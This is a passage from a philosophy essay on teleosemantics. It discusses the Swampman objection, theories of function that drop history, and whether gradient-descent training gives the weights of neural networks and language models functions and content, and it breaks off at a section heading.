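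Mann and Pain argue instead that teleosemantics doesn't have to meet the intensionality criterion. On Millikan's account, Fred has two mental structures, which she calls *unicepts*, for the same man. One responds to the name "Clemens" and to the sight of his neighbour in the street, and the other to the name "Twain". His beliefs have the same content, but only the later belief uses the unicept through which he knows his neighbour, so only that belief upsets him. It follows that Fred learned nothing new from the grocer, as far as content goes. A teleosemanticist who finds this too odd can look for another solution, since the basic theory doesn't depend on unicepts.

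Social practices may not solve the hard problem either, since a whole community can be wrong, as in Boghossian's example of 17,000 people who mistake a cow for a horse. Haugeland himself required that people be able to describe things properly by their community's standards "and still get their objects wrong" (quoted in *Conventionalism, Objectivity and Constitution*).

### Norms that guide nobody

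Papineau keeps norms out of the theory of content. *Norms of Intentionality* argues instead that norms are part of what content is, but that they apply to beliefs and not to believers. Glüer and Wikforss had argued that norms of content would have to guide thinkers. This leads to a regress, because thinkers can intentionally follow a norm only if they already have thoughts with content.

*Norms of Intentionality* bases its answer on a comparison with maps. A man draws a map of Eugene, Oregon from memory while a city planner draws a plan for changing the city, and by coincidence the two drawings are exactly alike. Where they differ from the current city, only the map is wrong. The man's drawing is a map because it *ought* to match the city, although a piece of paper can't try to obey an "ought". In the same way, a belief ought to match the world even if the believer doesn't care about the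 truth and couldn't have done better.

This is a very thin kind of "ought". In this sense, a mousetrap ought to catch mice even if it is wrong to use mousetraps. The argument that the "ought" is still genuine relies on the difference between a broken mousetrap and a plastic spoon. Neither catches mice, but only the mousetrap is failing, and judging that it is failing supposedly requires endorsing a standard for it. Yet an anthropologist could surely identify the mousetraps in a foreign society without endorsing any such standard. If so, this view may differ little from the view that functional norms are descriptive, since on both the standard depends on what a thing is for and gives nobody a reason to act.

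### What each side must give up

Teleosemanticists who treat functional norms as descriptive must give up the idea that selection alone explains why Jones *ought* to answer 125. The "ought" has to come from her own aims, morality or a rule her community accepts. If none of these applies, the only thing wrong with a false answer is that it is false. These teleosemanticists must also reject Kripke's demand that whatever makes it true that Jones means addition should justify her answer.

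Critics who follow Hutto and Myin have to give up the natural thought that a frog snapping at a shadow is mistaken about what is there, and hasn't just moved unsuccessfully. Tanney can keep that thought, at least for animals whose behaviour makes sense as rational, but she cannot explain the norms of thought in any other terms. She accepts this because she thinks every explanation already presupposes those norms.

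## Swampman and the dependence of meaning on history

On Millikan's theory, Smith's answer of 28 is a mistake because of what had happened to Smith and her ancestors. Someone exactly like Smith but without a past would therefore not have made a mistake. In 1987 Donald Davidson described such a person, and his example has become the best-known objection to teleosemantics.

### Davidson's case

Davidson imagines that lightning destroys his body while he is walking in a swamp. At the same moment, molecules in the swamp form an exact duplicate of him by chance. The duplicate, Swampman, walks home, greets Davidson's friends and writes philosophy papers, and nobody notices any difference. Nobody designed Swampman or copied him from Davidson, and he has no ancestors.

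Davidson wasn't attacking teleosemantics. His own theory also made a person's thoughts depend on the past, though not on biological functions, and he accepted that Swampman has no thoughts. Others found this hard to believe. In *Swampman, Etiology, and Content*, Lalor (1998) recalls a similar case that Christopher Boorse used in 1976. Boorse thought that if biologists discovered that the first lions had sprung into existence by chance, they would not withdraw everything they had said about the functions of lions' organs.

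As an objection to teleosemantics, the argument runs like this:

1. According to teleosemantics, a state has content only if it has a function that comes from a history of selection.
2. Nothing in Swampman has such a history.
3. So, according to teleosemantics, Swampman has no thoughts.
4. But Swampman does have thoughts.
5. So teleosemantics is false.

Davidson's story guarantees the second premise, at least for the moment when Swampman appears. Teleosemanticists have therefore denied that he has thoughts, argued that their theory would allow him to have them, or removed history from the theory.

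Teleosemanticists don't deny Swampman everything that Davidson had. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that all the chemical activity in Davidson's brain also occurs in Swampman's. He even has *narrow content*, if that means the closest thing to content that depends only on the present state of someone's body. But on their view, he has no states that are true or false. If he says "There's water here" beside a pool, he makes the same sounds and bends down to drink just as Davidson would have, yet he has not said or thought anything true.

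Some of Swampman's supposed thoughts are doubtful on other theories too. Papineau (2022), in *Swampman, teleosemantics and kind essences*, imagines a duplicate of himself and allows that it might be unable to think about his wife, whom it has never met. But he admits it seems odd to deny that the duplicate can represent the wetness of the water it is standing in.

### Water that is not H2O

Millikan and Neander replied in 1996 that Swampman has no thoughts, though it is natural to think he does. They compared the case to Hilary Putnam's 1973 thought experiment about a liquid that looks and tastes like water but is made of another substance, XYZ. People in 1700 would have called it water. Many philosophers think they would have been wrong, because "water" already referred to the stuff in rivers and lakes, which chemists later discovered is H2O. Millikan and Neander hold that investigation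 has similarly shown that having thoughts depends on having a certain history, so a Swampman could exist but couldn't think.

Biologists already use categories in which a thing's nature depends on its past, though this may seem strange. Resemblance alone does not make one animal the offspring of another. Papineau holds that an animal without tiger ancestors would not be a tiger, however closely it resembled one.

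Neander also explains why people readily credit Swampman with thoughts. In nature, anything as intricate as an eye has a history of selection, so people get used to inferring functions from organisation alone. That inference is reliable for natural organisms but fails in the Swampman story, where lightning made the eye.

Lalor strengthens this reply with another duplicate. He imagines that a clot blocks one of his coronary arteries just as lightning produces a copy of him, also clutching its chest. Something is wrong with Lalor's heart. People will say the same of the copy's heart, but only because they compare the copy with human beings. They could instead compare it with an imaginary species in which a healthy artery looks like the copy's, and conclude that the other parts of the heart are at fault. Nothing in the copy's present structure seems to favour either comparison. This is a better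 argument than the comparison with water, because to answer it critics must say what would make any of Swampman's states right or wrong.

According to *What really lives in the swamp*, many philosophers think Millikan disposed of the case, yet journals keep publishing papers about it. One reason may be that Millikan's reply is hard to accept when something important depends on it. David Braddon-Mitchell and Frank Jackson imagined surgeons who replace damaged parts of people's brains with silicon implants so that patients can form certain beliefs again. An exact copy of an implant forms by accident in the laboratory, and the surgeons use it by mistake. If the new implant worked perfectly, it would be absurd for the patient to complain that it had no history of selection.

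In *The Status of Teleosemantics, or How to Stop Worrying About Swampman*, Papineau reports an even more awkward question from a graduate student, Eilert Sundt-Ohlsen, who asked whether it would be all right to eat Swamppeople. Papineau first answered that they might be conscious even if they had no beliefs or desires, which would be a reason not to kill them. Sundt-Ohlsen replied that cows are presumably conscious too, and most people eat them. Killing a person is so much worse because people make plans and form relationships, which they could not do without thoughts.

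### Only the actual world

These examples persuaded Papineau in 2001 to stop calling the intuition about Swampman mistaken. He distinguished the role of a belief, which is roughly what it does in a person's mental life, from the states that fill that role. He argued that teleosemantics is only the claim that states with a history of selection fill the role in the actual world. If Swampman existed, states without such a history might fill it, and he might well have beliefs.

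Papineau supports this with his own version of the water comparison. Someone dying of thirst in an alien desert would gladly drink XYZ, but this is no objection to chemistry. The traveller cares about what the liquid does, while chemists describe what fills that role here. Similarly, we would care about Swamppeople because of what their states do, whatever their history.

Papineau admitted that real Swamppeople, unlike imaginary ones, could be a problem for teleosemantics. A few might be tolerable exceptions, as molecules of heavy water are for the theory that water is H2O. But if there were many, selection would not be what believers have in common, and teleosemantics would be false.

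In *Teleosemantics, Swampman, and Strong Representationalism*, Peters (2014) argues that many creatures have been like Swampman in the respect that matters. At some point in evolution, a random mutation gave an animal, C1, the first representation, or what would have been the first on a less historical theory. Whenever a certain kind of thing was nearby, C1 went into a new inner state, which made her respond in a way that helped her survive. Her offspring inherited the state and responded in the same way. The state could represent in the offspring because it had a short history of selection by then, but it had no such history in C1. Peters adds that every type of representation must have had a first owner, so there have been other cases like C1.

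Papineau can no longer say there are no actual cases, but C1 is much less troubling than Swampman. Few people have firm opinions about whether a simple animal's brand-new reaction is true or false, and each first owner is followed by a long line of descendants that the theory handles well. Even so, the Stanford Encyclopedia lists Porter (2020) as another critic who finds actual cases, and Sebastián (2017) argues that it is enough if such cases are possible for all we know.

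Other critics object to the distinction between the role and what fills it. Braddon-Mitchell and Jackson replied in 2002 that Papineau's position was hardly different from *analytic functionalism*, the view that "belief" by definition means whatever state plays a certain causal role. Selection is then a further fact about the states that happen to play that role in our world. Peter Schulte added in 2020 that a theorist who admits even the possibility of a Swampman with thoughts can't also say what thought consists in by appealing to selection. This seems right, because if there could be thoughts without selection, then selection is at most how thoughts came about in our world. Kripke's sceptic wanted to know what makes it true that Jones means addition, and selection looks like the wrong kind of answer if Jones could mean addition without it.

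### Papineau changes his mind

By 2022 Papineau had given up the actual-world reply and concluded that Swampman "definitely wouldn't represent". He thus returned to the view of Millikan and Neander, but now had to answer another objection from Schulte, that history is not related to representation in the way that H2O is related to water.

Water is the liquid that covers 71 per cent of the earth, but nobody thinks that this is what water *is*. According to Schulte, this is because being H2O explains the features by which people recognise water, such as its boiling point, and covering most of the earth does not. People recognise a representation by what it does. What Swampman's brain does depends on its present structure, and the same is true of Davidson's brain, so Schulte concludes that history is the wrong sort of thing to explain it.

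Papineau replies that the nature of a kind has to explain why certain features go together across its members, not how each member comes to have them. His example is swallows, bats and dragonflies, which all have sharp senses, fly nimbly and have large mouths or beaks for their size. They did not inherit these features from a common ancestor, but share them because selection shaped each group to catch insects in the air.

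Papineau finds a similar cluster of features in animals that represent things. They have separate states for related circumstances, such as prey in different directions. They can recognise the same thing by different signs, as a monkey recognises a leopard from several angles. They build complex representations from simpler ones, such as representations of edges, and learning improves their responses. These abilities evolved many times, and Papineau thinks they go together because selection favoured animals that fitted their behaviour to their circumstances. He therefore thinks this kind of selection is what makes something a representational system.

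This answers Schulte's claim that only present structure could do the explaining, but it may not settle what to say about Swampman, who has the whole cluster by coincidence. Like everyone else, Swampman will usually get what he is after when his supposed beliefs are true. Someone mainly interested in that pattern could reasonably say that he represents things. Papineau himself allows that it can be productive to study representation without assuming that functions are historical.

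### Theories without history

Some philosophers keep the link between content and function but define function differently. On Bence Nanay's account, a trait has the function of doing something if doing it *would* contribute to the organism's fitness. A damaged heart has the function of pumping because pumping would help its owner. Nanay applies this to the representations that guide actions most directly. To pick up a cup, a person has to represent its approximate location, size and weight. A state represents the cup's location if carrying information about that location would contribute to the person's fitness. Swampman's states can meet this condition as soon as he appears.

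Timothy Schroeder bases functions on regulation. On his view, a state represents something if a system in the organism regulates the state to match that thing, much as the body regulates its temperature. Mark Bauer uses Cummins's causal-role functions instead. Hundertmark (2023), in *The Dilemma of Ahistorical Teleosemantics*, argues that all these theories face a dilemma because they depend on what the systems that make or use representations are disposed to do.

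If those dispositions depend on the actual state of the organism's body and surroundings, content is too easy to lose. A blindfolded woman's visual system will not correct its states to match the scene in front of her, so on Schroeder's theory those states represent nothing, although she can still hallucinate or imagine a scene. On Nanay's theory, an animal with no chance of reproducing might lose the representations that guide its actions, because nothing it did would contribute to its fitness. Nanay uses these representations to distinguish actions from mere movements, so losing them would imply that the animal could no longer act, although a solitary animal in a cage obviously does.

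The alternative is to say what the system would do in standard conditions. A sugar cube in cling film is still soluble because it would dissolve in water under standard conditions, which don't include cling film. Similarly, a visual system might keep its dispositions because it would correct its states if it were connected to healthy eyes in good light. But Hundertmark asks what makes those conditions the standard ones. The natural answer is that they are the conditions in which everything works as designed, which in biology means as selection shaped it, so the theory would still depend on history.

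This resembles the dilemma about optimal conditions, which the historical notion of Normal conditions was supposed to avoid. Hundertmark presents the link between standard conditions and selection only as the most plausible answer, and he has not ruled out others.

He thinks the best escape is to make functions depend on what traits of a *type* do. In Gualtiero Piccinini's version, a trait's functions are the regular contributions that traits of its type make to goals like survival and reproduction. The blindfolded woman's visual states keep their content because visual systems like hers usually work. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, the relevant population may extend into the past, so Piccinini weakens the role of history but doesn't entirely remove it. Hundertmark doubts that this helps with Swampman, who belongs to no population of animals unless resemblance is enough. If it is,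 the theorist again faces Lalor's question about the blocked artery, and has to say why Swampman must meet human standards and not those of some other possible creature.

### The argument from consciousness

The objection is harder to dismiss when it concerns experience. Many philosophers think that a person's conscious experience at a given moment depends only on the physical state of their body at that moment. If so, and if Davidson was conscious when the lightning struck, Swampman is conscious too. If he has a sensation of red, it presumably seems to him that something red is in front of him, and that state already has content and could be right or wrong.

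Teleosemanticists have blocked this argument in two ways. Dretske denied that experience depends only on the present state of the body, and accepted that Swampman would not be conscious. Neander and Papineau allow that he might be conscious but deny that consciousness guarantees content. Papineau thinks that states with the same conscious character could have represented something else, or nothing at all. On this view, Swampman could have the sensation without it representing anything about the world. That is hard to imagine, but less drastic than saying he feels nothing when he burns his hand.

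Peters argues that Dretske's position also has trouble with C1. Dretske and Michael Tye hold that conscious experience *is* a certain kind of representational content. If content requires selection, then the first animal with the right sort of inner state was not conscious, although her offspring were conscious and behaved exactly as she did. Consciousness then seems to make no difference to behaviour, and it is hard to see why it evolved.

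Tye once tried to avoid such results by saying that Swampman's states get their content from whatever they track while he is doing well in his surroundings. (He later agreed with Dretske that Swampman would not be conscious.) Peters replies with a variation on C1. Suppose she wastes energy avoiding harmless slithery animals. Her inner state does her no good, so on Tye's proposal it has no content and is not conscious. If the animals then catch a disease that is deadly to C1, avoiding them helps her, and the same state can become conscious. The example gives a good reason not to combine a theory of consciousness with a theory on which content depends on past or present usefulness. But it does not affect teleosemanticists like Neander, who do not combine the two.

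### When Swampman would begin to think

Swampman has no history when he appears, but he soon begins to acquire one. If Swamppeople had children who existed because their parents' eyes and hearts had worked well, the children's eyes and hearts would have functions. Lalor thinks Swampman himself could acquire functions sooner than that.

Suppose a fly is bothering Lalor when his duplicate, Swampman, happens to appear near another fly. Each raises a hand to wave his fly away. At that instant Swampman's inner state is not about the fly. But he follows it with his eyes and adjusts his hand as it moves, and he would soon stop if nothing were there. Lalor argues that this feedback is a reason why the state persists, much as selection is a reason why hearts persist, so within moments the state is about the fly. Swampman gains his other thoughts gradually, as he comes into contact with trees, people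 and names.

According to Lalor, Millikan and Neander hold that learning can give someone new contents only if evolution has already given them some basic ones, such as representations of edges. Without these, Swampman could appear to learn but would acquire only replicas of beliefs. Lalor calls this chauvinistic because it favors one way of acquiring functions over others that do the same job. His view that Swampman can acquire contents through learning alone seems reasonable for anyone who already counts learning as a source of functions, but he has to explain why feedback from one wave of the hand is enough to make the state about a fly rather than just something small and dark.

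In the forum post *Teleosemantics & Swampman*, Abram Demski defends a version of teleosemantics on which the meaning of something is what it "has been optimized to reflect". He points out that this could refer to a thing's past or just to its present structure. If structure is enough, Swampman has thoughts from the start, but the universe contains so many moving gas particles that some will briefly spell out "1+1=2", and that would mean something too. If history is required, the gas means nothing, and Swampman's thoughts gain meaning only as his brain starts to improve them. Demski regards this mainly as a choice between definitions. A commenter on the post suggests that the two cases can be separated without history, because Swampman has systems that produce and use his states and the gas does not.

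### Smith's duplicate

Having producers and consumers of representations may be enough to distinguish Swampman from a cloud of gas, but it doesn't determine when he is wrong. Suppose the lightning produces a duplicate of Smith, who always forgets to carry when she adds. When asked for 19 + 19, the duplicate answers 28. Most people would say she has made a mistake, but her dispositions can't make it one, because they fit addition without carrying. Millikan could appeal to the training that gave the original Smith the purpose of adding, but the duplicate had no training and only seems to remember it.

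If Nanay extended his theory to arithmetic, it would provide a standard based on which answers would help her, not on which answers she is disposed to give. But the helpful answer varies with her situation. In a shop it would help her to answer 38, and in an examination with a misprinted answer sheet, 28. Her community could also provide a standard, if she joined people who add in the ordinary way and let them correct her. That standard would apply only once she had dealings with them, and a whole community can share a mistake.

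Papineau justifies the appeal to history differently. In 2001 he agreed with Braddon-Mitchell and Jackson that ordinary people can tell which conditions make a belief true without knowing anything about selection. He values history because it helps investigators understand how a mind works, just as learning that a spinning wheel was built as a bicycle would help someone puzzled by its odd features. But being able to tell that 28 is wrong does not explain what makes it wrong. Selection and training offer an explanation that does not depend on what Smith is now disposed to say. Anyone who holds that her duplicate is also mistaken needs another explanation that is equally independent of the duplicate's own dispositions. Teleosemanticists who keep history have to accept that the duplicate gets nothing wrong at first.

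## Whether gradient descent gives parts of a model functions

Training might give machines a standard of correctness, as it may have given Smith one. An *artificial neural network* is a program that turns numbers into other numbers. For example, it might take the brightness of each point in a photograph and calculate the probability that the photograph shows a panda. It does this partly by multiplying its inputs by many adjustable numbers, called *weights*. These usually start at random values, and a training program changes them until the outputs are good enough. No network has ancestors in the way that a heart does, so whether its parts have functions depends on whether this training history is close enough to selection.

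### Selection within a lifetime

Millikan uses derived functions to explain how people can think about things their ancestors never encountered, but several philosophers think learning can also confer functions directly.

Dretske was one of them. Butlin (2022), in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, sets out three conditions from Dretske's later work. An internal state must correlate with something in the creature's surroundings, the creature must learn to behave in a certain way when it is in that state, and it must learn this partly because of the correlation. Suppose a bird pecks at whatever it finds, and the red pellets taste good. A state of its visual system that correlates with red pellets becomes connected to pecking, and the bird starts to seek them out. That state now has the function of indicating red pellets, even if no bird had ever encountered one before.

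In *Teleosemantics and the free energy principle*, Mann and Pain (2022) treat a rat that learns to press a lever for food in much the same way, counting the rat's earlier lever-presses as the "ancestors" of its present ones.

Kingsbury (2008), in *Learning and Selection*, accepts that this sort of conditioning may be selection but doubts that most learning is. Papineau had suggested that a child learns to say "blue" because adults approve when the child says it about blue things. She objects that infants can tell colours apart long before anyone could reward them for it, and that children can learn words without such approval. On the definition she uses, selection requires repeated copying, with variation, in which some items leave more copies than others because of how they interact with their environment. A process without copying can only sort things. Waves sort the rocks on a beach by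 wearing away the soft ones sooner than the hard ones, but this doesn't give the hardness of the remaining rocks the function of resisting waves.

Garson (2016), in *A Generalized Selected Effects Theory of Function*, argues that a trait can acquire a function without being copied, by doing something that makes it last longer than its rivals. His example is synapses, the connections between neurons, which don't reproduce but do survive or disappear. Garson and Papineau, in *Teleosemantics, Selection and Novel Contents*, imagine a rat in a new place where red things are edible and blue things are not. One synapse connects a neuron that responds to red with a neuron that starts feeding, and another synapse does the same for blue. Eating red things brings a reward, so the brain keeps the "red" synapse and eliminates the other. The surviving synapse then has the function of causing the rat to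 feed.

Garson first excluded the rocks by pointing out that they don't form a population, because how fast one rock wears away doesn't affect the others. Critics replied with the example of rocks in a tumbler, which grind one another down. Garson now says that the members of a population must be of the same type and must affect one another's prospects by using common resources, as animals do at a waterhole. This excludes the rocks in the tumbler because they share no resource.

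### How gradient descent works

Most networks learn by *gradient descent*. The training program gives the network an example, compares the output with a target, and computes the error, a number that measures how far apart they are. Then it changes every weight by this rule:

new weight = old weight − rate × slope of the error

The slope for a weight is how steeply the error would rise if that weight increased slightly and all the others stayed the same. The rule lowers the weight if the slope is positive, since increasing it would make the error worse, and raises it if the slope is negative. The rate is a small number that keeps the steps short.

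An invented network with two weights, w1 and w2, illustrates the rule. Its first input, x1, is 1 if a fruit is round and −1 if it isn't. Its second, x2, is 1 if the fruit is red and −1 if it isn't. The output is w1·x1 + w2·x2, and the target is 1 if the fruit is edible. The error is the squared difference between target and output, so its slope with respect to each weight is −2 × (target − output) × that weight's input.

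Suppose that every fruit in training is round, red and edible, that both weights start at 0, and that the learning rate is 0.1. The first output is 0, both slopes are −2, and both weights rise to 0.2. The next output is 0.4, both slopes are −1.2, and both weights rise to 0.32. The weights keep rising in smaller steps until they settle at 0.5. The output is then 1, both slopes are 0, and the rule stops changing the weights.

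### Whether this is selection

Gradient descent meets Dretske's conditions fairly easily. Butlin's example is AlexNet, a network from 2012 that sorts pictures into 1,000 categories. After training, some pattern of activity inside it goes with pictures of pandas, and this pattern causes the output "panda". Training tended to preserve the weights that connect the two because the pattern went with pandas. (Butlin takes this as an objection to Dretske's theory of *agency*, since AlexNet doesn't seem to be an agent, but he accepts that its parts have functions.)

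Gradient descent also resembles what Shea calls learning from feedback. Shea names learning specifically because a more general rule, that anything has a function if it persists because of its effects, would give functions to too many things. Christopher Boorse's counterexample was a leak in a gas hose that persists because the gas poisons anyone who comes to mend it. According to Butlin, selection and learning both involve a system with features that can stay or change, an environment, inputs from it, outputs that affect it, and feedback that determines which features stay. A network in training has all of these, if a collection of labelled pictures counts as an environment.

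The definitions that require copying are harder to meet. Kingsbury gives three necessary conditions for one thing to be a copy of another. The two must share properties, the original must cause the copy to exist, and the copy must have some of those properties only because the original did. A weight's new value meets all three conditions relative to its old value, because the update rule computes the new value from the old one. But Kingsbury doesn't claim that the conditions are sufficient. Even if they were, each value has exactly one successor, so no value leaves more copies than any other.

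Garson's definition fits better, though imperfectly. A network usually has the same number of weights after training as before, so no weight outlives another. But a weight that has fallen to zero has no effect, so one could treat it as a connection that training has eliminated. The weights also share something like a common resource, the error that remains to be removed. If the redness weight in the fruit network had stayed at 0, the roundness weight would have risen to 1. It stops at 0.5 because the redness weight has removed part of the error. This stretches Garson's definition, since he says his theory is about biological functions and not artefacts.

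Goldstein and Levinstein (2024), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, argue that training is a form of artificial selection. Traits that improve an animal's fitness are more likely to persist, and so are arrangements of weights that reduce a network's errors. On their view, an arrangement of weights gets its function from helping to reduce error. They see an important difference in that mutations are random, while gradient descent changes weights in the direction that lowers the error. They think this doesn't matter to teleosemantics, because natural selection and training are both optimisation processes, which give a clear sense to the idea of a goal and of normal and abnormal ways of pursuing it.

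They seem right that randomness is unimportant. A more serious difference is that Millikan requires a history in which items with a trait did better than actual competitors without it, and gradient descent has no such competitors. The training program works out from a single network how the error *would* change if each weight were different, then adjusts all the weights at once, rather than trying out many slightly different networks and keeping the best. In the basic version of the method, the new weights replace the old ones even if they turn out to be worse. This is like a breeder studying one greyhound, calculating which changes to its legs would make it faster, and making those changes, which most people would call redesign rather than breeding.

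If something can have a function without having had actual competitors, it may also be hard to say which things have functions and which don't. A marble sinking through a bowl of honey moves roughly in the direction of the steepest slope and stops where the slope is zero. Being at the bottom of the bowl is not the marble's function, even though its position follows much the same rule as the model's weights do.

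The marble is easier to exclude than it looks, because it has no inputs or outputs and nothing compares what it does with a target. It therefore lacks most of the features on Butlin's list. The lack of competitors in gradient descent does depart from Millikan's definition, but Mann and Pain maintain that teleosemantics needs only some similarity between learning and natural selection that matters for explanation. In both, a thing's past effects explain why it is as it is now. The weights in the fruit network stay at 0.5 because they produce the right output at that value, and the rule would have moved them if they had produced a different one.

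Garson lists three things that a theory of function should do, and an account based on gradient descent can do all three. First, the theory should explain why a thing exists by citing its effects, and this account explains the weights' values that way. Second, it should separate functions from accidents. Suppose the fruit network had a third input that was always 0 during training. The slope for the third weight would also always be 0, so this weight would keep its random starting value, and anything it did later would be an accident. Finally, the theory should allow for malfunction. If a faulty disk changed the roundness weight to 0 after training, the network would give the wrong output for a round red fruit, and we could say which part had failed.

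Some networks contain something like competitors. Goldstein and Levinstein describe an experiment by Neel Nanda and colleagues (2023) on a small network that learned modular addition (addition on a clock face). At first the network memorised the sums it was trained on and did badly on new ones. After about 10,000 more passes through the data, it had acquired a general method that also worked on new sums, and it then lost the parts that did the memorising. Both methods gave the right answers in training, so the error alone can't explain why one displaced the other. But training programs often add a penalty for large weights, and under such a penalty a method that needs less total weight can displace one that needs more. This case looks much more like the rat's two synapses than the fruit network does.

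Wu (2026), in *The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis*, is more sceptical about learning as a source of representation. Wu grants that training tunes a network's states to patterns in the data, but thinks it is a further question whether the network uses those states as being about anything. Wu also objects that Dretske's account of learning assumes a system that is already organised in the right way. It does, but this makes the account circular only if describing the organisation requires the notion of content. A network about to begin training is organised to multiply, add and apply the update rule, and none of these operations is about anything. Wu's doubt about use is more justified, because showing that a state has a function does not yet show that it has content.

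Gradient descent is therefore probably not selection in Millikan's sense, but it does much of what her theory needs selection to do. A strict follower of Millikan could instead say that the weights have derived functions. Brandon Conley has proposed that synapses could derive their functions from the mechanism that prunes them. A network's weights could likewise derive theirs from the training program, provided the program has a function of its own.

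### What the training data separate

In the first version of the fruit example, training gave roundness and redness equal weight. Suppose instead that round red fruits, with inputs (1, 1), alternate with round green ones, with inputs (1, −1), and that all are edible. The first fruit is red and raises both weights to 0.2, as before. For the green fruit that follows, the output is 0.2 − 0.2 = 0, so the roundness weight rises again, to 0.4. The redness weight returns to 0 because its input is now −1, which reverses the sign of its slope. After two more fruits the weights are 0.64 and 0, and they eventually settle at 1 and 0.

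If both networks are then given a round green fruit, the one trained only on red fruit outputs 0 and the other outputs 1. Training separated roundness from redness only in the second network, because only its data included a round fruit that wasn't red. But every fruit in that data was round, so training didn't separate roundness from anything else the fruits all had in common, such as being fruit.

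In the frog's pond, darkness and nourishment always occurred together in flies, but their causal roles distinguished them because only the nourishment kept frogs alive. Roundness and redness can't be distinguished this way in the fruit network, because neither nourishes the network and the error depends only on the output and the target.

A defender could appeal to whatever made the target 1. Perhaps someone tested each fruit for sugar, or wrote down "edible" on seeing that it was round. Sugar or roundness would then help explain why the network's outputs counted as right. But the update rule uses only the number 1, which is the same however it was chosen. And if a person's judgement determined the target, the explanation includes a state that already has content.

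### Functions from designers

People build networks for a purpose, so perhaps the parts of a network get their functions from its designers, the way a voltmeter gets its function from its designers. This account may be enough for someone who only wants to know what a network's states are about. It does not help explain what meaning is, because it relies on the designers' intentions, which already have content.

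People choose the training examples, supply many of the targets and decide when to stop. Their thoughts therefore help cause the final weights, but the weights' functions need not *consist* in what anyone thought, just as the function of a trait that spread because peahens preferred it need not consist in their preference.

Designers' intentions and training can assign different functions, so the two sources can be told apart. If a worker labels a picture of a fox "dog", training moves the weights towards the answer "dog" for that picture, although everyone involved wanted "fox". Or suppose the designers of the fruit network wanted it to respond to roundness but trained it only on round red fruit. If functions come from the designers, the network is supposed to respond to roundness, but if they come from training, nothing favours roundness over redness. A language model, which learns to predict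 the next word of a text, depends even less on anyone's labels, because its targets are words that people mostly wrote for reasons unrelated to training a machine.

The people who built AlexNet intended it to classify pictures, but they had no intentions about what any particular weight should do. If designers' intentions were the only source of functions, the network as a whole would have a function but most of its parts would not.

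The derived functions that a follower of Millikan might prefer depend more on designers. As Butlin notes, every real learning process is a product of natural selection or design. If the training program has its function only because programmers intended it to reduce errors, then the functions of the weights depend on those intentions too. The defender can answer that programmers have copied gradient descent from one another for decades because it reduced errors, and have dropped methods that didn't. Millikan accepts this kind of copying history as a source of functions for tools. But the history depends heavily on programmers' judgements about what works, even if only as causes, and functions that come directly from the changes to the weights don't require it.

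### Which parts have functions

Besides weights, the other candidates for having functions are *activations*, the many temporary numbers a network computes for each input. Goldstein and Levinstein think that the representations are activations. But training preserves only the weights that produce and respond to activations, which themselves disappear when the network goes on to something else. So it seems best to say that functions belong primarily to weights, and that an activation has a role because of the weights on either side of it. Garson and Papineau say something similar about the rat, whose synapse has the function while the synapse's activity is the representation.

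A single weight is often too small a unit to have a function of its own. In the first version of the fruit example, any two weights that add up to 1 give the right output. The trained weights came out equal only because both started at 0. If they had started at 0.7 and −0.3, each step would still have changed them by the same amount, and they would have finished at 1 and 0. Training enforced only the total, so the function of producing the right output belongs to the pair, and how the total is split between the two weights is an accident.

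This network has the same final weights as the one that trained on green fruit as well, so the two give the same output for every fruit. But in one, training pushed the redness weight back to 0 whenever it rose, while in the other the weight happened to end up there. On a historical theory, only the first has been trained to ignore redness. Anyone who thinks that Swampman has Davidson's thoughts will find this hard to accept.

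Garson and Papineau allow a group of synapses to have a function together if the brain strengthened them as a group. A group of weights in a large network could have a function in the same way, but researchers would have to find the group. Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, argue that researchers need to identify the parts of a model that carry content and explain how each contributes to success or failure at a task. Finding an activation that correlates with something isn't enough, and they cite a proof by Gröger and colleagues (2026) that accidental correlations between a model's activations and outside properties multiply as models grow.

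The program computes a separate slope for every weight, so the whole network need not be the only thing with a function, even though the error measures only its final output. Gradient descent gives credit to parts more precisely than natural selection does, because an animal lives or dies with all its organs together. But each slope depends on the values of all the other weights at that moment, so a weight may help in one way early in training and in quite another way later.

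This raises the question of which period counts. Many language models first learn to predict text, and then a second stage of training favours answers that people rate highly. A group of weights might survive the first stage because it helped predict what people write, and the second because it produced answers that people liked. If only recent selection matters, as Griffiths and Godfrey-Smith proposed for the emu's wings, the later function replaces the earlier one. Garson allows a trait to have conflicting functions. In his example, evolution gave the brain's reward system the function of pursuing things like food, and a person's history with cocaine may also give it the function of pursuing cocaine.

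The weights usually stop changing when training ends, but they presumably keep their functions, because what they did in training still explains their present values. Butlin likewise thinks that a system trained to act remains an agent after its designers have frozen its weights.

Butlin thinks, however, that a system can have functions without having goals. A heart, for example, has a function but no goal. AlexNet learns to give a better output for each picture, but its outputs don't affect which picture comes next. In *reinforcement learning*, a system receives rewards, and its actions affect the situations it faces later. It can therefore learn to make a move that brings no immediate reward but leads to one several steps later. Butlin thinks that only this kind of training gives a whole system a goal.

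### Copies

A company may run thousands of copies of a model it has trained. The copies have not been through training themselves, but they still have functions on Millikan's theory, because their weights were copied from weights that did something useful, and they exist partly because the original weights did it. A file that matched the original by chance would have no functions, at least until someone began to copy it for what it did.

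Copying also introduces competition between versions of a model, which gradient descent lacks. Developers often train several versions, copy those that do well and abandon the rest. Some versions then leave more descendants than others because of their effects, and developers may train the descendants further and choose among them again. This selection satisfies Kingsbury's definition much better than training does.

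But developers select among whole models when they choose which to copy. Copying a file copies every weight in it, including weights that never made any difference, just as animals that survive because their hearts pump blood also pass on hearts that thump. To find out which parts were responsible for a version's success, we would still have to look inside it. The success may also have little to do with accuracy, since developers care about cost and speed as well. Training could have given a model its weights because they predicted text well, while developers made ten thousand copies of it because it was cheap to run.

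## What a trained language model's internal states would represent

In *pretraining*, the first stage of training, a language model learns to predict text one *token* (a word or part of a word) at a time. Later training, which may favour answers people rate highly, is called *fine-tuning*. Suppose that both kinds of training give functions to groups of weights, and so give a role to the activations between those groups. Those activations might represent the world, what people believe about it, or only patterns in text.

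When people are wrong, whether a state is correct can depend on which of these possibilities holds. The Great Wall of China isn't visible from the Moon, but many people have written that it is. A model might have an internal state, W, that makes it answer "yes" when asked whether the Wall is visible from there. W is mistaken if it is about the Wall, but it may well be correct if it is about what people believe or which words tend to follow which.

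### Two conditions for being about the world

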